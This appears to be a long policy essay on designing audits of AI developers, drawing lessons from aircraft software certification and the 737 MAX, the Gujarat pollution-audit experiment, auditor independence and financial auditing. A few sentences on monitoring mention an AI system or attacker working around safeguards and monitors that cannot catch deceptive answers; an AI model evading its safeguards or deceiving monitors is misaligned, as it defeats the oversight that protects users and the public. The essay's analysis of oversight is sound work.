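Most of the evidence for aircraft software concerns how people built and checked it. The checking can be very thorough. At Level A, for example, engineers must base their tests on the requirements, and the tests must exercise the code's branches in detail. Rushby points out that this rule also forces the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code, and exposes code that no requirement calls for. DO-178B doesn't state these purposes, so a manufacturer could propose a substitute that achieves one but not the others. People writing criteria for AI audits could avoid this problem by recording what each criterion is for.

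It is less clear how such work supports a failure rate. Level A has only one more objective than Level B, yet the tolerable rate is a hundred times lower. Rushby's answer is that careful work makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous flaw at all:

chance of failure ≤ chance of a flaw × chance that a flawed program fails

Nuclear regulators typically assume that the software has a flaw and test it until the second factor, the chance that a flaw causes a failure, is below about 1 in 1,000. Aviation regulators give no credit for such testing and in effect set the second factor at 1, so the first factor, the chance of a flaw, must meet the target alone. Rushby doubted that DO-178B could make that chance low enough. From incidents in service, he put the actual failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If the extensive testing that aircraft undergo anyway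 brings the second factor down to 1 in 1,000, the chance of a flaw is about 1 in 10,000. This rough estimate is far higher than one in a billion.

Redundancy is the most powerful way to reach very low failure rates. In an example from the FAA's guidance, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed without anyone noticing, and the remaining system fails once in a million hours. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses both at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers have some hope of measuring the 10⁻³ and the 10⁻⁶ separately.

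Multiplying failure probabilities works well for pumps and wires that wear out at different times, but two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Separate teams can write separate versions, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates. An AI developer that uses one model to monitor another has even less reason to assume independence if it trained both on similar data.

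Aircraft in service accumulate operating hours that laboratory tests can't, but those hours are evidence only about the design that flew and the conditions it flew in. Service history can mislead when a manufacturer reuses an old system for a new purpose.

### Checks by the manufacturer's own engineers

Examining all this evidence takes more engineers than the FAA employs. US law lets the agency delegate some of the work to qualified people outside it, and for decades the FAA has approved individual engineers who check compliance on its behalf while working for the manufacturer. Under a newer arrangement, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a company, and a unit inside the company makes the compliance findings.

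Rushby acknowledges that delegating checks to the manufacturer can look like the "fox guarding the henhouse". The argument for delegation is that insiders may know their system better than any outsider, and that far more people can do the checking. The same argument supports internal audit teams at AI developers. Unlike those teams, an ODA engineer can give approval that counts legally as the regulator's, even though the manufacturer pays the engineer's salary and decides on promotions.

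Delegation is also normal outside the United States. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator stays engaged and oversees it properly, which the FAA did not do for the MAX.

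### How the 737 MAX passed

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. For a changed design, the rules require a fresh assessment only of what has changed and what the changes affect. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that it did not adequately address how multiple separate changes would work together or how pilots would cope with them.

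One change was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed and later adapted it for low speeds. According to JATR, this turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one.

Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), citing the Indonesian accident report, notes that Boeing classified an MCAS malfunction as "major". The FAA allows a major failure to happen about a hundred times as often as a hazardous one. The ban on single points of failure covers only catastrophic failures, so it didn't apply either. Boeing let MCAS act on data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would needlessly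 push the nose down.

The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed, following FAA guidance, that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately adjust the trim to relieve them. In both accidents, the crews faced several alerts at once and did not respond this way. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) asked the FAA to change how manufacturers test such assumptions. MCAS could also reset and push the nose down again after the pilot had corrected it. Satcom Guru questioned how a system that could keep doing this escaped a "hazardous" rating.

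The FAA might have caught the error if it had understood what MCAS had become. JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the design changed, and that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The draft manual for pilots had described MCAS, but the final one did not, so the FAA board that judged training needs wasn't fully aware of it. The FAA's Boeing office had delegated a high percentage of the approvals, and some of the office's engineers had little experience with key parts of the aircraft. JATR also heard of signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA.

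The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual telling crews how to handle a runaway stabiliser, and the MAX kept flying. In a risk analysis that December, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, and the FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days later.

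### Two verdicts on the FAA

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and went through an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. JATR was milder and put more weight on staffing, communication and outdated guidance. The two accounts are compatible, since an agency that has grown too close to a company may also fail to hire enough people to challenge it.

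Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the regulatory system was broken, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. JATR was less sure that the aircraft complied, because the documents were so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. But it agreed that, as systems become more complex, meeting every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

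The MAX also fits a pattern that Rushby had identified years earlier, in which essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. MCAS broadly did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous. Similarly, an audit that checks an AI developer against its own framework can fail to detect that the framework itself is bad. Davis and colleagues note that aerospace practice calls for testing the whole system when faults arise at that level, which AI audits rarely do.

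### The reform and the door plug

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. The safety issues the FAA (2022) listed from its review included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its strength. The redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. It requires the FAA to approve individual engineers in units like Boeing's, bans manufacturers from interfering with their work, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical design information. It also led the FAA to revise its guidance on hazards, which now emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. These changes address what went wrong with MCAS, but most of the reform concerned design, and the next major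 failure was in production.

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The approved design was sound, but the NTSB found that this aircraft was missing four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair and hadn't recorded this, so nobody knew to check the bolts afterwards.

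The FAA responded with a six-week audit of 737 production. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product checks, and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems failed 7 of 13, according to a presentation that The New York Times obtained. At Spirit, mechanics had used a hotel key card to check a door seal. Boeing already had an FAA-approved quality system, so the failures reflect as much on earlier oversight as on the factory. The NTSB later named the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audit planning as a contributing factor in the accident.

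The FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. It had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself since 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with the two alternating weeks. Boeing kept its broader delegated authority throughout, and the FAA renewed it for three years from June 2025, so in 2026 Boeing employees still make findings on the FAA's behalf.

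### Investigation, reporting and mandatory fixes

Much of what the public knows about these failures comes from people who had not approved the aircraft. The NTSB determines the probable cause of accidents and issues recommendations, but it doesn't write operating standards or certify anything, so it can criticise an FAA decision without defending one of its own. The FAA may reject a recommendation but must reply publicly. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the NTSB took part in the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries because Boeing built the aircraft in the United States.

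Investigators also need to hear about mistakes that didn't end in a crash. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. It removes names before sharing reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's role matters because pilots are unlikely to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. The AI industry has no comparable industry-wide system, and the dismissals at OpenAI are unlikely to encourage staff to volunteer reports of problems.

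If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator under its authority to carry out an inspection, repair or change of procedure. But a directive is effective only if the action it requires is adequate. The directive after the Lion Air crash reached operators quickly, but it relied on pilots to handle a fault that Boeing needed to remove.

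### How much credit certification deserves

In 2019, JATR put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. The two counts may use different definitions, and a single year's rate can be low by chance. In 2025, a collision over Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash killed 260.

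Certification must account for some of this record, but nobody has isolated its share from the effects of pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, which all improved over the same decades. Rushby credits the largest recent gain to a ground-proximity warning system, which mostly eliminated a kind of accident that had caused half of all aviation deaths. He limits his praise to airlines and airspace run to North American and Western European standards. Airlines elsewhere fly many of the same certified aircraft types, so if their records are worse, design approval can't explain the difference.

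Rushby thinks software certification works mostly because of the conditions around it. A few experienced companies build aircraft, designs change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, and investigators study every accident. He wrote that no passenger crash had been attributed to software error, a claim that has been hard to maintain since the MAX crashes. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence on whether its recommended practices work. A government that copied aviation's paperwork for AI without the conditions Rushby describes could easily fail to get the results it hoped for.

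### Certifying machine learning

Aviation regulators now have to decide how to approve software that engineers train instead of writing line by line. DO-178C calls for each piece of code to be traceable to a requirement, but no one can say which requirement a given weight in a neural network satisfies. Testing every branch of the code also shows little about how a network will behave, because its behaviour depends mostly on its weights.

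The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and then shows that the trained model performs well on data it hasn't seen. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on formal specifications.

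A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a companion process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It covers models that engineers train before approval and then freeze. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service. AI that keeps learning is far harder to certify because it changes after the check.

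Engineers can also avoid relying on the network alone. Rushby describes a design for conventional software in which a much simpler program monitors a complex one. If the complex program breaks a safety rule, the monitor raises an alarm so that other systems ignore that program's output. The monitor may be simple enough to verify thoroughly. This design suits a network that estimates a runway's position, because a monitor can compare the estimate with other instruments. It's much harder to write a simple monitor that recognises when an answer is deceptive or would help someone build a weapon.

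### What AI auditors would have to do without

An aircraft engineer can start from a long list of known failures and work out what each would do to the aircraft. Developers of general-purpose AI have only partial lists, and some of the failures they fear most would involve a system or an attacker working around the safeguards. Unlike a sensor fault, such a failure could be timed to do the most harm. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards also makes little sense if the second fails because someone has learned how to get past the first.

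AI systems also have much less stable designs than aircraft. The 737's basic design dates from the 1960s, and even with a design that stable, Boeing relied too heavily on old assumptions. An AI developer may replace a model within months and change its filters or tools in between, so evidence about one version is weak evidence about the next.

An AI product that answers 100 million requests a day handles about 3 billion in a month, far faster than any fleet accumulates flight hours. But AI developers lack a dependable way to notice failures. Everyone knows when an airliner crashes, but a model can give a user dangerous help without anyone at the company finding out.

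The FAA can ground an aircraft, and airlines comply within hours. The Illinois audit law relies on fines. The European Commission can go further and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but nobody can recall every copy once the model's weights are public. Even the power to ground works only if the regulator is willing to use it early. The FAA had that power but did not ground the MAX during the 132 days between its two crashes.

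## Who chooses, pays and vets the auditor

Under the Illinois law, an AI developer must hire an outside auditor, but the developer chooses and pays that auditor. California's rules for AI auditors also let the developer choose. Listed companies pay their own financial auditors too, so the arrangement is normal. But a field experiment in India found that it can make audits very unreliable, and that changing it can fix most of the problem.

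### When leniency pays

An auditor that reports a serious problem risks losing the client. An auditor that hides the problem risks its reputation, lawsuits and perhaps its licence if the truth comes out. If the auditor cares only about money, leniency pays when:

profit lost by reporting honestly > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose an honest report would cost an audit firm $2 million in future profit, and exposure of a false clean opinion would cost it $40 million. Leniency is then more profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 5%. For a small firm with only $5 million to lose, that threshold rises to 40%. A large firm with many clients usually has more reason to be honest about each of them, unless one client brings in much of its income. This calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which matter to many auditors.

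An audit firm gains business by being known as strict when an insurer or investor decides whose reports to trust, but it may gain more by being known as lenient when clients only need a report to satisfy the law. Credit ratings offer some evidence that financial interest affects judgement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

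Several features of the AI market encourage auditors to be lenient. Frontier developers are few, so losing one as a client could cost a specialist auditor a large share of its income. A lenient audit may be unlikely to be exposed, because the developer redacts the published report and many dangerous answers never become public. The Illinois Act penalises developers but not auditors that sign careless reports, and it creates no right for members of the public to sue, though auditors might still be liable under ordinary negligence or contract law. However, AI safety attracts so much attention that a single exposed failure could ruin an auditor's reputation.

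### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which is supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollutants in its air and wastewater. Under the rules, auditors needed relevant degrees and recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose certification for inaccurate reports.

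Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The low price suggested that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to use private auditors. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

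1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the average cost and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
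4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old rules, to test how accurate ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have made up figures that showed compliance without looking too good.

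Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings at these plants as within the limits, compared with 56% in the back-checks, a gap of 29 percentage points. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement can't just reflect better firms joining the scheme.

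Average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping these readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

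The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because moderately polluting plants had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to disconnect the plant's utilities, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

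### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced the assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and 473 plants were too few to test each part alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show which part a government could safely leave out.

When the accuracy bonus started a year later, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing, so something else could have changed then. Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks also helped on their own. Audit firms reported more accurately on plants under the old rules when they had recently had a back-check at another such plant.

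Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one. If a regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the work, they will skip measurements. Without checks on their work, better-paid auditors could keep the extra money and still report whatever the plant wanted.

The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have found ways to collude with the people checking them. The researchers put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

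### How far the result carries to AI

Auditors respond to who hires them and who checks them, and this very likely applies to AI too, but the particular design is harder to copy.

Back-checks work when a second team can measure the same thing again. A college could take another sample from the same chimney and compare it with the legal limit. A second AI auditor could rerun Norvale's 10,000 hacking requests on the same version of the model, or pull the same release logs. It couldn't check a promise of "appropriate" safeguards this way, because two honest auditors might disagree about what counts as appropriate. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy has the same problem, and could teach them to imitate whoever checks them.

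Random assignment requires several capable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few organisations have all the specialists in biology, computer security and machine learning that an AI audit may require. A new auditor also needs time to learn how the company works. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, which would suit AI developers.

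The effect on pollution may carry over least well. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their power and often did. The Illinois Attorney General can seek fines that a large developer would barely notice, so more truthful audits might not change much at the companies, though the audits would still give customers and legislators better information.

AI evaluators also differ from other auditors in their motives. Many joined the field because they worry about AI, so they are unlikely to routinely invent results. Their bias is more likely to appear in what they agree not to test, or in how they word a finding after the company objects, and back-checks of individual measurements would miss both.

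### What the state laws leave out

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and California's law (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) both ban payment that depends on the auditor's findings. Neither includes the rest of the Gujarat design.

| | Gujarat reform | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
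| Who pays? | A central fund, at a flat rate | The developer | The developer, at "reasonable market rates" |
| Can pay depend on the findings? | Only on their accuracy | No | No |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Yes, for 20% of readings | The law doesn't require it | The law doesn't require it |

The ban on result-based pay stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The risk of being replaced was the main pressure on auditors in Gujarat, where the state at least limited how long a plant could keep the same firm. California's reference to market rates also offers limited protection, because a market rate can be too low to pay for a proper audit, as it was in Gujarat.

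The Illinois audit report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages those conflicts. In California, an IVO must be operationally independent of the company and must tell the state each year about funding changes that bear on its independence. The state must have procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest or careless work. Gujarat could also withdraw an auditor's certification, but without back-checks it had little chance of catching false reports.

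According to the June 2026 digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405*, the bill would bar registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. It would also bar them from an audit if they had a financial, business or employment relationship likely to impair their independence. These rules would help, but an auditor could still wait until the audit was over to ask for a job. Finance has a stricter rule that makes certain members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client.

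### Other ways to choose and pay

The most direct alternative is for a regulator to assign the auditor. A developer couldn't then choose an auditor for being lenient or dismiss one for being strict. But officials may choose badly, especially when they know less about AI than the companies do, and a government in a dispute with a developer could send it a hostile auditor. Random assignment from a list of qualified firms would reduce the risk of a hostile choice, but only if the list were long enough. Developers will also object to showing their secrets to a firm they didn't pick, though strict confidentiality rules could address much of that concern.

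The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. It would keep private firms as auditors, partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse, so political pressure could also influence the assignments.

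An opt-in industry fee would fund the clearinghouse. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a company that disliked its assigned auditor could presumably leave. That would restore much of the pressure on auditors to please the companies they audit, which assignment is meant to remove.

A compulsory levy would avoid this. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering its law, though not of the audits. If six developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, roughly the lower estimate that Brundage and colleagues gave for AAL-2, the levy would have to raise $6 million a year, which is small compared with their revenues. Setting the auditors' fee is harder. If it is too low, auditors will cut corners, as they did in Gujarat, and if it covers whatever they bill, they have no reason to control costs. A levy also does little if the developer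 still chooses the auditor.

Insurers could pay for audits instead, or refuse to cover companies that haven't been audited. Because insurers must pay for accidents, they have a reason to want to learn about problems early. Underwriters Laboratories is an old precedent. An insurance investigator founded it in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products that were causing fires. Insurers funded it at first, but it later came to depend on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested.

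Miles Brundage, who led the work on AI Assurance Levels, told Fortune that insurers might require audits both of AI developers and of businesses that rely on their models. The main objection, as with AIUC, is that an insurer has little reason to worry about harm that its policies don't cover. The largest developers can also go without insurance, and a developer could shop for an undemanding insurer just as it might shop for an undemanding auditor.

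The European think tank interface recommends that governments expand their own evaluation bodies and fund private assessors through grants and competitions. Grants would let new evaluators start without developers' money. A government evaluator wouldn't need to please a developer to get its next contract, but it would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more.

For legally required audits, assigning the auditors and funding them through a compulsory levy seems the best of these options. Until there are enough auditors for this, Illinois could pay a second team to recheck a random part of each audit. Duflo and colleagues would expect rechecks alone to have a limited effect, because clients could still favour lenient firms. But rechecks would make those firms more likely to be caught, and they could start with only a few qualified people.

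The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

### Accounting firms and AI evaluators

Many people who write about AI auditing would gain from a larger market for it. Malackowski and Malackowski, who founded the AI assurance company AIQA Global, argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that Illinois has called for a profession that doesn't yet exist. In the foreword to EY's *AI assessments* (2025), the head of an accountants' association calls for assessors with the right skills and ethical foundation. EY is an accounting firm and has an interest in winning such work.

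Brundage's nonprofit institute, AVERI, doesn't plan to carry out audits, but its funders include a company that sells AI insurance and is behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies have also donated. These ties are a reason to look for support for AVERI's arguments from people with less at stake, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

Malackowski and Malackowski describe the choice between accounting firms and specialist evaluators fairly well. Accounting firms know how to check a company against stated controls, document the evidence and sign an opinion. They would need to hire or borrow people who understand frontier models. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know how to test models for dangerous abilities, but have less practice checking whether a whole company followed its rules. Desai agrees that technical evaluators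 and assurance professionals each bring something necessary, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

Neither group is clearly more independent. Accounting firms have formal independence rules, and they have so many other clients that one frontier developer is unlikely to dominate their income. But they also do business with AI companies. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to its roughly 470,000 staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers, calls for evaluation organisations inside AI companies to have no other significant commercial business with them. That condition could exclude some of the largest accounting firms from doing this work at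 some of the largest developers.

The letter, which more than 100 people signed, also rules out ownership or governance of evaluators by frontier AI companies and any reward that depends on the findings. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. These are sensible minimums, but they barely cover philanthropic donors or evaluators' careers.

METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. This removes the fee as a source of pressure, but METR still depends on developers for access. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on joint research. Illinois law bans a financial interest in the other party, which a joint study doesn't necessarily create, so Malackowski and Malackowski overstate the law when they suggest that it forbids exactly this kind of relationship. Joint research could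 still make an evaluator reluctant to upset a partner.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's longer set of independence rules. By Bak-Coleman's reading, the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the rules can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. He imagines an evaluator who co-founded the company he is testing, gets money from his father's charity, and receives a lucrative job offer from his sister, who still works at the company.

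The example is exaggerated, but the concern about jobs is realistic. People with both technical and governance skills are scarce, and AI companies often hire them away. A strict ban on former employees becoming auditors would exclude some of the people who best understand how a developer works. A ban on auditors working for the auditee for a year or two after an audit seems easier to justify, though they would probably need higher pay to accept it.

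An evaluator can also reduce its dependence on access. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to it. That gives Redwood more freedom to criticise. But an auditor without official access couldn't do the Illinois audit, which depends on internal records, and a legal right to those records helps only the auditor the developer has chosen.

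Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, even though questions remain about the field's science and independence.

Mixed teams are the most likely solution to the shortage. Brundage suggests combining people from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities. An accounting firm could sign the report and take responsibility for it, while subcontracted evaluators test the models. The experience requirement in the Illinois law allows this. The independence rules would then have to cover the subcontractors too, because an accountant who can't judge a technical finding alone may have to rely on a subcontractor with a conflict of interest.

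### Accreditation

Suppose Norvale gets its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, reviews the certifier's procedures and staff, watches some of its auditors at work, and can suspend its accreditation.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the basic requirements for certifiers of management systems. It allows certifiers to take fees from their clients, but treats dependence on those fees as a threat to impartiality that must be managed. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision on the certificate. Certifiers may not advise companies on setting up the systems they certify, and anyone who has advised a company must stay off its audit for two years. These limits on advice would deal with Desai's example of a firm that helps to design a developer's controls and then reports favourably on them.

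ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including what their staff must know about AI. A firm that certifies factories' quality systems well can't assume the same auditors are competent to assess how a developer manages AI risks.

Accreditation is a weaker check than the back-checks in Gujarat. An accreditation body normally arranges its visits in advance, so auditors know when someone is watching. It mainly checks whether the certifier follows a sound process, whereas the back-checks tested whether the auditors' findings were right. Certifiers also pay the bodies that accredit them, which gives those bodies the same kind of conflict of interest that certifiers have. EU law reduces this conflict by having each member state appoint a single, non-profit national accreditation body. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete.

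An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier isn't necessarily qualified to do the Illinois audit. The accreditation covers certifying management systems, and doesn't show that the firm can judge a test for bioweapons knowledge or investigate whether a developer kept its promises about a particular release. The EU's general-purpose AI code isn't much clearer about who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the question.

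Another option is to license individual auditors, as governments do with accountants and doctors. A licensing body could discipline a person who signed a false report, even if that person had moved to another firm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) examines the case for making AI assurance a profession, and describes current work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Licensing too early could entrench the wrong skills, because nobody yet knows which methods will work best on frontier models. It could also help existing firms keep newcomers out.

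California's IVO designation could become the closest American equivalent to accreditation for AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state to consider existing audit standards when it writes the criteria, so it could borrow from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006. The bill also requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies have useful knowledge, but they would be helping to decide who is fit to audit them. Losing the designation would hurt an auditor only if customers cared about it, since neither state requires developers to use an IVO.

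## Financial auditing: public inspection of private auditors

A listed company, like an AI developer in Illinois, hires and pays its own outside auditor. But financial auditors have settled accounting rules to judge companies against and detailed standards for their own work. In the United States, a public body has inspected that work since 2003, and research suggests that inspections improve audits. Standards alone didn't protect investors in Enron or Wirecard, whose auditors had mature rules but still gave clean opinions on badly misstated accounts.

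### How the parts fit together

Suppose a listed company reports that it holds $300 million in cash at a foreign bank. The criteria for auditing this claim are accounting rules, which define what counts as cash and when a company must disclose that it can't freely spend it. American companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and companies in many other countries follow International Financial Reporting Standards.

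Auditing standards govern how the auditor checks the claim. For a balance this large, the auditor would normally write to the bank and ask it to reply directly, so that the company can't alter the answer. The engagement partner, the accountant in charge of the audit, decides whether the evidence is sufficient and signs for the firm. In the United States, a second partner from outside the team first reviews the main judgements, and the firm must name the engagement partner in a public filing.

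The company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, hires the audit firm, agrees its fee and hears about any disagreements with management. If the cash turns out not to exist, investors may sue the auditors as well as the company, and a regulator may fine the firm or bar the partner. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) may also select this audit for inspection and check the file for the bank's reply.

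### How American auditing standards developed

Before 1933, no general federal law required American companies to have their accounts audited. Some senators wanted government auditors to do the work, but Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of certified public accountants, argued for private ones at a Senate hearing in 1933. When a senator asked who audited the accountants, Carter replied, "Our conscience." The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it demand annual audited accounts from listed companies.

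Neither Act explained how to carry out an audit, and the profession had little guidance of its own. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, mostly inventory and money owed by customers. Its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had neither checked the inventory in person nor written to the customers, and professional custom didn't require them to. The accountants' institute made both steps normal practice in 1939.

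From 1941, the SEC required every audit report to state whether the auditor had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The institute's members didn't approve a general written set of those standards until 1948. The Illinois law uses almost the same phrase, so it has a precedent for requiring compliance with AI audit standards before anyone has written them down. But accountants in 1941 already had licences, shared training and decades of common practice to rely on, and AI auditors have much less.

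### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, kept debts and losses off its balance sheet by moving them to partnerships, some of them run by its own chief financial officer. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave such a partnership out of its accounts if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the capital and met some other conditions. At least one partnership, Chewco, did not meet even this low standard. In November 2001, Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

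Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had given Enron clean opinions throughout. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Together, these fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a scandal would hurt the firm far more than losing Enron as a client. But the careers of the Houston partners who ran the account depended on keeping it.

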